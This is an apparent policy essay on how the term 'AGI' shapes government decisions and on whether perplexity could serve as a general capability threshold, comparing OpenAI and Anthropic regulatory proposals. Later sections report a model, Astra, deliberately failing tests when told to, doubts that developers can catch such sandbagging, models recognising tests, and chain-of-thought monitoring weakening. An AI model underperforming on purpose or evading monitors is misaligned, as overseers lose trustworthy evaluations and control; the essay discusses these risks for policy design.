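At a conference on the EU's next long-term budget on May 20, 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen (2025), *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

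The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature. It named Altman, Amodei, Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

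In an open letter on November 10, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In the letter, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they call her remark "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". A week later, more than 200 people had signed it.

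The letter names the three executives as the Commission's sources but omits Bengio, which makes the sourcing look worse than it was. Still, citing him adds little support for the date, because the *International AI Safety Report* he chaired, published four months before the speech, treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all possible.

Forecasts like these tend to lose their caveats when officials repeat them. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in August 2025 that powerful AI was on track to be "buildable end of 2026", but added that there were many reasons it might not happen. Von der Leyen's "we expect" included no such caveat, and it carried the authority of a public institution.

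The executives' record is also mixed. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September the blogger Zvi (2025) estimated in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that the true figure was about 40% of all code. He thought Amodei had mainly misjudged how fast people adopt new tools, and a commenter noted that it was unclear whether Amodei meant code at Anthropic or across the whole economy. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. An official could reasonably have taken the direction of Amodei's forecast seriously and ignored the date.

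The forecast probably did not matter to von der Leyen's argument. She wanted a more flexible budget, because 90% of the current one was allocated from the start and less than 4% could be moved to meet new needs. She used AI and natural disasters as examples of an unpredictable future. Her conclusion, that nobody can say where innovation will lead by the end of the next budget, would hold even if she had never mentioned human reasoning, and it fits poorly with a forecast that gives a confident date.

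The Commission defended her on similar grounds. A spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that it was only saying progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the next year. That is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen", unless "approach human reasoning" means something well short of human level.

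Loose talk of AGI may be more serious in a policy document than in a speech. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote the AI Continent plan, in which the European Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They connect such speculation with electricity use and public spending. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The Commission was also spending about €7 million over three years on a text-generating tool for its staff.

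But an office chatbot doesn't depend on AGI, and data centres also run ordinary software. To show that AGI talk changed the spending, Shrishak and Birhane would need evidence such as an internal cost estimate that was higher because the people who wrote it expected AGI.

Von der Leyen's forecast now looks more accurate than its critics probably expected. By September 2026, Astra was solving unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median human tester on nearly every level. The scientists had called the forecast inaccurate before 2026 began. But there is no agreed test of "human reasoning", and the forecast could be roughly right even though it rested on poor evidence.

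### After GPT-5 disappointed

Many people found GPT-5 underwhelming when it came out on August 7, 2025. Two days later, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported.

Sacks was arguing against the scenario in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. In the full post, reproduced in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he observed that the leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were specialising. He thought none of this would happen during a rapid take-off. He also argued that models still needed detailed prompts and people to check their output, so "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are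 as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post that Zvi quotes.

When people attach warnings about AI to a forecast of AGI, a disappointing model can discredit both. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that Sacks and others might get "a false sense of security". It attributed the disappointment to the model's name, because buyers expected a GPT-5 to be much larger than GPT-4 and OpenAI had given the name to a refinement of its existing models. GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete.

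One of these officials, Sacks, explicitly used the disappointment to dismiss the danger of job loss. His podcast co-host, Jason Calacanis, had predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030, and Zvi wondered whether Sacks would call that prediction disproved too.

The accusation goes beyond the evidence when it comes to biological weapons and hacking. Sacks's post does not mention either danger or name GPT-5, and he acknowledged that the situation could change. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for government testing of frontier models for national-security risks and for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and neither official's post rejected the plan.

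Sacks's reasoning would still be a poor guide to those dangers. In the week of his post, OpenAI was treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, as a precaution. If competing models really were close together, others were probably near the same threshold. Sacks also expected open models, which anyone can download and modify, to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Users can strip the safeguards from such models. OpenAI had deliberately retrained its own new open model to test this risk and reported that it stayed below High, but a later model might not. The balance of power that Sacks welcomed makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also makes a capable model easier for an attacker to find.

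Zvi accepts Krishnan's claim if "imminent" means within six months or a year, but not if it means within the next several years, which governments have to plan for. He compares the claim to someone in 1911 deciding that a 1906 warning about a growing risk of war had been a false alarm. Less than 13 months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. This shows that GPT-5's disappointing launch was a poor guide to the following year's dangers, though it doesn't settle whether AGI was near in 2025.

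Someone can doubt AGI and still take the danger seriously. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on Zvi's article, was "more sure than ever" that language models would not scale to AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes that included a transformed world and human extinction, and thought policy should be largely the same whether or not such systems counted as real general intelligence.

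There is little evidence that the reaction to GPT-5 changed any government decision. Zvi says officials were using the reaction to structure public policy, but he bases this on their posts. Whatever the mood was in 2025, it did not last, since President Trump was signing an accord on "Super Intelligence" a year later.

### Waiting for the day it arrives

In May 2025, amid debate over whether OpenAI's o3 was already AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AGI is not a milestone* that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when someone has built it, with no need for debate. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" and would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety.

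The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to come from diffusion, the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They also distinguish capability from power. A model capable of running a power station has no power over it until people connect the model to the controls. Whether a system transforms society therefore depends on decisions people make after its release, which tests on release day cannot reveal.

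Nothing followed from Brockman's welcome to the AGI era, much as predicted. However, a verified declaration of AGI would have had consequences under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, so such a declaration can have practical effects if people have agreed beforehand to act on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a bolder claim in their subtitle, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their argument is more convincing about the economy than about hacking, which is the hardest case for it. An attacker with a working exploit can use it without waiting for an industry to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that defenders can use the same models and that developers can restrict access, as OpenAI did with Astra. But restrictions only help if the developer recognises the capability in time, so the threshold still matters.

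*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, extends the criticism to AI research and describes six traps. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people believe they share a goal because they use the same word for it. For example, a minister and the head of an AI company could both promise to prepare for AGI while the minister is thinking of unemployment and the executive of losing control of a model. Another is "generality debt", the habit of postponing decisions about what a system should be able to do, and for whom, because a general system will supposedly do everything.

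The other traps are poor science built on vague concepts, treating a value-laden goal as neutral, letting incentives and luck determine which goals researchers pursue, and excluding people outside the field from that choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals at once and that a wider group of people set them.

These arguments are conceptual, and the paper does not measure whether laboratories that pursue AGI do worse research than others. OpenAI's first safety framework is partly a counterexample, because OpenAI invoked AGI there and still set thresholds for particular dangers. Its vague ambition may even have encouraged its staff to write these specific rules.

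The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is evidence that it is a mistake for governments to wait until someone announces AGI before they examine automated research. A government that had waited would have missed most of a year of faster progress.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project high national priority.

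Its definition of AGI combined two very different standards. The system had to match or exceed people across all cognitive domains, and it would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard by equalling an ordinary adult, while the second is closer to superintelligence. A programme director would need to know which of the two Congress was funding.

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. If AGI would give its owner a lasting military advantage, and if China was trying to build it, an American government could hardly ignore the possibility. A state programme might also protect a dangerous model from theft better than a company could.

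Each of those conditions needs evidence. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence "threadbare". Sacks observed that companies kept overtaking each other, which is evidence against a lasting lead, at least in 2025. Automated research could change that if it lets the leading company extend its lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AGI development and the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to be neither easy to recognise nor immediate in its effects. A country could be the first to build AGI by some agreed definition and gain little if a rival adopted the technology more widely.

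A simple example with invented numbers shows why picturing AGI as a prize encourages haste. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of finishing first, and three more months of safety testing would cut one country's chance to 30%. If the winner gets benefits worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, the delay lowers that country's expected benefit from 50 to 30. If the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40, its expected benefit falls only from 50 to 46. The expected loss from the same testing is therefore five times as large under the winner-takes-all view. If both countries hold that view, each has a reason to skip the tests, and a public call to race by one gives the other a reason to believe that it is in a race.

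Talk of AGI is only one source of this pressure. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two members of the commission, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. Sacks dismissed AGI as overhyped and, in the same post, praised competition because it "helps America win the AI race". Much of the rivalry would probably remain even if people stopped using the term.

The proposal's direct influence also looks limited. The Pentagon's new steering committee is meant to study technologies that could lead to AGI, not to run a crash programme to build it. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in November 2025, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. The United States calls its 2026 talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which suggests that grand language about AI can serve diplomacy as well as competition.

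### Why some people still want the word

Broad warnings have helped to put AI safety on governments' agendas. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, for example, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The connection with AGI is closer in Britain. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That month the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build AGI, which he called "God-like AI", and in June the government appointed him to lead the taskforce. It became the AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks in 2026. The government announced the money before it appointed Hogarth, so his essay cannot explain the funding,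 but he was alarmed about AGI and built a body that tests for specific dangers.

Product releases may have done more than predictions to make the debate about regulation and preparing for AGI serious. Transformer attributes that seriousness largely to the release of increasingly impressive models. Legislators who had used GPT-4 could see for themselves that AI had changed, without relying on executives' claims.

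Talk of AGI also covers harms that fall outside most thresholds, because it raises the question of what happens when machines can do most of what people do. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and job loss has never fit thresholds based on thousands of deaths or sudden damage. Gradual loss of human control is even harder to capture by testing a single model. A company might let AI systems draft its plans, then approve its spending, then choose its managers. Each step could be sensible on its own, and no model would need to cross a threshold.

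But a government cannot act on that question until it has split it into narrower ones. For jobs, it would want employment figures for exposed occupations, and for loss of control, a record of which decisions people can still reverse. A date for AGI would provide neither. It could even mislead a government about gradual loss of control, because officials might assume that no control will be lost before then.

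Some researchers think the term is clear enough for planning, as long as people don't expect it to be very precise. Zvi uses "AGI" in what he calls its central senses and argues that a real possibility of it within years means people shouldn't act as though it were decades away. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher he quotes, says that even a good chance of AGI within ten years warrants strong action, and that whether the median forecast is six years or 15 makes little difference to what people should do.

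This is a fair defence. Governments prepare for pandemics without knowing which virus will cause the next one, and could reasonably fund AI safety research or train inspectors on the same basis. But when Greenblatt gives an example of a change that *should* alter strategy, he uses a narrower measure, a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance of fully automating AI research within three years. The term AGI may be precise enough for deciding whether to prepare, but he needs a more specific measure to decide when to change strategy.

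### What experiments have tested

No published experiments appear to have tested how the word AGI affects officials' judgement of a risk. The evidence for all four effects consists of cases and arguments.

The closest experiments studied the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In three survey experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or described its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

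That is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about a ministry, which does have a fixed budget and staff. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read alarming headlines, so the study also did not test the concern raised after GPT-5, that people would relax when an alarming prediction seemed to fail.

Markus Langer and colleagues found in 2022 that people's views of an automated decision system changed with the name researchers gave it, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". Nobody seems to have tested whether people also respond differently to the terms "AGI" and "dangerous capability".

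Researchers could easily test whether talk of AGI changes policy recommendations by giving several hundred policy staff the same summary of a model's biology results. A third would also read that the developer's president had called the model AGI, another third would read that critics had found it a disappointing step towards AGI, and the rest would read nothing about AGI. If the groups recommended different safeguards, the difference would come from the talk of AGI, because the evidence of danger would be identical.

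## Could a general measure of intelligence serve as a threshold?

Each threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers one kind of danger, such as hacking or biological weapons. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes overall. Their post on OpenAI's website, *People must remain in control of the future*, has two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

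Altman and Brockman want to measure progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing. Such monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence*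 (2023), which suggested a cap on how much AI capability could grow each year and an international authority, like the one for atomic energy, to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. It is the exponential of their average negative logarithm:

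perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 1.

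Suppose a second model splits the same text into six shorter tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole text a probability of 1/64, so they predict it equally well, but the second model's perplexity is 2. If developers had to stop once perplexity fell below 3, the second model's developer would have to stop while the first model's developer could continue. A developer could also avoid stopping just by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its model's perplexity.

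*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this objection, but counting per byte of text removes it. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds about one letter of English, and a text has the same number of bytes however a model divides it. If the text in the example is 12 bytes long, each model needs 6 bits of information to encode it (because 64 is 2 to the sixth power), or 0.5 bits per byte.

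Companies would still have to test their models on the same text. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well and may predict medical notes badly, so the choice of text could change which company reaches the threshold first.

### What OpenAI's scores show

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a base model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then draw out its abilities with methods such as prompting and reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that the base model's perplexity is therefore the best single sign of progress.

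Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, which companies usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores are for a fixed sample of internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. He gives log-perplexity, the average before the final exponential step. The second column converts it to perplexity, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

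| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

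This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of a few data points from one company, and Pachocki matched them to abilities afterwards. OpenAI also changed its post-training over the same years, which may have contributed as much to some of the new abilities. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. He does not know what will appear near 0.7 and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for it.

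He wants a limit soon because he expects AI to start improving pretraining. OpenAI's models made a sudden leap in mathematics at about 0.76, and he thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. He doubts that monitoring research would keep up. OpenAI's scores already improved steeply in 2026. He attributes most of this to long-term research and computing power, though AI helped design the latest models. A limit based on perplexity would apply however much of the research AI had done.

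### Pachocki's caveats, and some others

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a shared measure, including that companies use different test texts and training data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also raised this issue. Pachocki hopes more openness will lead to a fair way of comparing models.

He also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. O'Shei adds that nobody can tell from the score how an agent will behave once it has access to other software.

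The third problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Every text is partly unpredictable, such as in the name a programmer picks for a variable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of 0. As models approach the minimum, the same improvement in score represents a larger gain in intelligence. If the minimum is 0.60, going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error that remains. If the minimum is 0.40, the second drop would remove only 22%. A regulator choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would therefore not know how much extra intelligence it was allowing.

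The most serious problem with a limit based on perplexity is that perplexity doesn't reflect gains made outside pretraining. Pachocki says letting a model reason at length makes it drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. A better harness has the same effect, since Nvidia's additions to Claude Opus 5 raised its game scores without changing the model. A company that reached the limit could therefore stop pretraining, use its computing power for reinforcement learning, and keep building more capable systems. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would be needed to detect these gains.

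Companies currently compete for the lowest perplexity. A limit would also give companies close to it a reason to report a higher one, perhaps by testing an earlier version of the model. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because the test text is private code and OpenAI doesn't share the base models. An inspector would need access to each company's models and a secret set of newly written text to test them on.

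One advantage of perplexity over ordinary tests is that a model probably can't hide its abilities as easily. Astra could fail tests on purpose when OpenAI told it to, but developers measure perplexity on a base model, which they have not yet trained to follow instructions.

### Other general yardsticks

The main alternative in law is a threshold based on the computing power used in training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is a much better threshold measure than compute, though perhaps not exactly right, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. If a new method trains the same model with a tenth of the operations, the model can fall below a compute threshold even though its perplexity hasn't changed.

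Unlike perplexity, Epoch's Capabilities Index (the combined benchmark score behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up) measures the finished model, including any gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But the result depends on which benchmarks go into it. Astra went from behind several rivals to joint first when Artificial Analysis revised a similar index. Lawmakers could freeze one version, but models would eventually get nearly full marks on its tests, and the index would stop distinguishing between them. Pachocki expects perplexity to last longer, since the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly useless by the time of GPT-4.

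METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Non-specialists can understand a limit of "two months of skilled work" more easily than one of 0.70. But long tasks are expensive to build, and a model's performance on software tasks is a poor guide to its ability in biology.

| Measure | What it measures | Can outsiders check it? | Link to harm |
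|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Roughly, from the chips and how long they ran | Indirect, and weakens as methods improve |
| Perplexity | How well the base model predicts text | Only with access to the model and a shared text | Indirect; dangerous abilities have appeared as it fell, at one company |
| Epoch's index | Performance across many benchmarks | Mostly, for released models | Indirect; general scores and hazardous knowledge have risen together |
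| METR's time horizon | Length of task completed half the time | Partly, for released models; long tasks are costly to build | Closer for automated research and long cyberattacks, weak for biology |

None of these measures fits OpenAI's first principle, which concerns how far AI exceeds people. A log-perplexity of 0.76 isn't above or below any human level of intelligence, and a person's skill at guessing the next token of code would be a strange standard. The definitions of AGI that do compare models with people can't measure improvement past their top level, which is "better than everyone" on Google DeepMind's grid and 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' score. METR's scale uses human working time, but it has no value for a task that no person could complete. Developers can limit how much a score improves from one model to the next, but nobody has yet shown how to limit how far superintelligence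 exceeds people.

### The case for one general limit

A general intelligence threshold could cover dangers nobody has thought of. Domain thresholds, such as OpenAI's for biology, cover only dangers developers have imagined and know how to measure. If Pachocki is right that the next abilities will be surprising, tests for known dangers could miss them.

The fear of losing control of AI is also about general ability. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Even excellent filters on biology and hacking would not make such a system easier to understand.

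They also argue that a cautious company would lose less by stopping if every company had the same limit. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. But the Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open models would accept a shared cap, and notes that no scores are available for companies other than OpenAI. Until they are, nobody can tell which companies, if any, a given limit would hold back.

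### The case for separate limits

A domain threshold specifies a route to harm, so the developer knows what to guard against. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the developer can filter questions about pathogens without restricting other uses. A general measure, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70, doesn't identify a route to harm, so it gives the developer no basis for choosing a particular safeguard.

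OpenAI would make the safeguard general too. Developers now monitor reasoning models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects the main current alignment checks to work less well as models improve, and expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested. He suggests that developers stop at the limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Such a safeguard suits the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes, but it would do much less against a thief who runs a stolen model without the monitor.

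A general limit can also stop the wrong model. Suppose the limit is 0.76. One model scores 0.79, but its developer kept dangerous biology out of its training and gave it no special practice at hacking. Another scores 0.74 but had months of reinforcement learning on breaking into computers. The limit would stop the first model and allow the second, though the second is probably more dangerous. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 had similar general ability but different hacking and biology skills, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

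As a middle option, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would give companies that crossed a threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. These thresholds would cover the capability most likely to produce unforeseen capabilities, without limiting intelligence itself. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately slowing AI outweigh the downsides.

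### What Anthropic proposed the same day

Also on November 30, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but said companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. His principles use several triggers, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail.

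| Principle | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company starts training a new frontier model, begins using it internally or releases it | The company must assess the risks; it must also disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A frontier model poses an unacceptable risk to society | Regulators can block its release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | A company develops models at or near the frontier | Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's |
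| Speed limit on self-improvement | A frontier model is much more capable than earlier ones | The company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation; the regulator can extend this |
| Pacing the frontier | A model reaches a capability level without safety and security to match | Regulators can block its training or deployment |

An inspector could easily date some of these triggers, such as the start of a training run, but the last two depend on measuring capability. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's phrase "certain capability thresholds", which could refer to general thresholds or to ones specific to a danger.

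Anthropic's earlier proposals point towards thresholds for specific capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's accompanying framework covers "the most capable models". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted to replace the compute figure with capability thresholds eventually, because it expected dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

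Anthropic also took some steps voluntarily. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the work wasn't good enough by then. It is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security research.

Outsiders would have trouble checking either step. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on October 26. The blog still accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

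Legislation would replace Anthropic's own judgement with a regulator's, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the audits would have real enforcement power. He notes that Anthropic already maintains one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

### Combining the two

OpenAI has proposed a measure but no one to enforce it, and this would fit fairly well with Anthropic's proposal for a regulator that has strong powers but no score for deciding when to use them. For example, Amodei's waiting period requires a way to decide whether a new model is much more capable than earlier ones. Lawmakers could define that as an agreed fall in perplexity per byte on a secret text, or an agreed rise on a benchmark index. Either change alone would start the wait, so a company could not avoid it by relying on reinforcement learning.

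A general score could also decide when a company has to test. Once a base model beat the previous best score by a set amount, the company would have to run every domain test and look for unexpected abilities before staff used the model for anything else. The domain results would then determine the safeguards. Models that gained their skills in later training would need a second round of tests before release, because the first round would miss cases like the hacking model in the example above.

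Perplexity is probably good enough for both of these uses, because a mistake does little harm. If the trigger is too sensitive, a company wastes a few weeks on unnecessary tests. A hard cap has to be set more accurately, since a cap in the wrong place could block a useful model or allow a dangerous one. The right place is hard to find because perplexity's floor is unknown.

A cap would also need an agreed test of whether people can monitor a model, so that companies would know how to get past the cap. Inspectors might tell a model to misbehave secretly in 100 of 1,000 tasks and require the developer's monitors to catch at least 95 of the 100. OpenAI has admitted that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose, so it might well fail such a test today.
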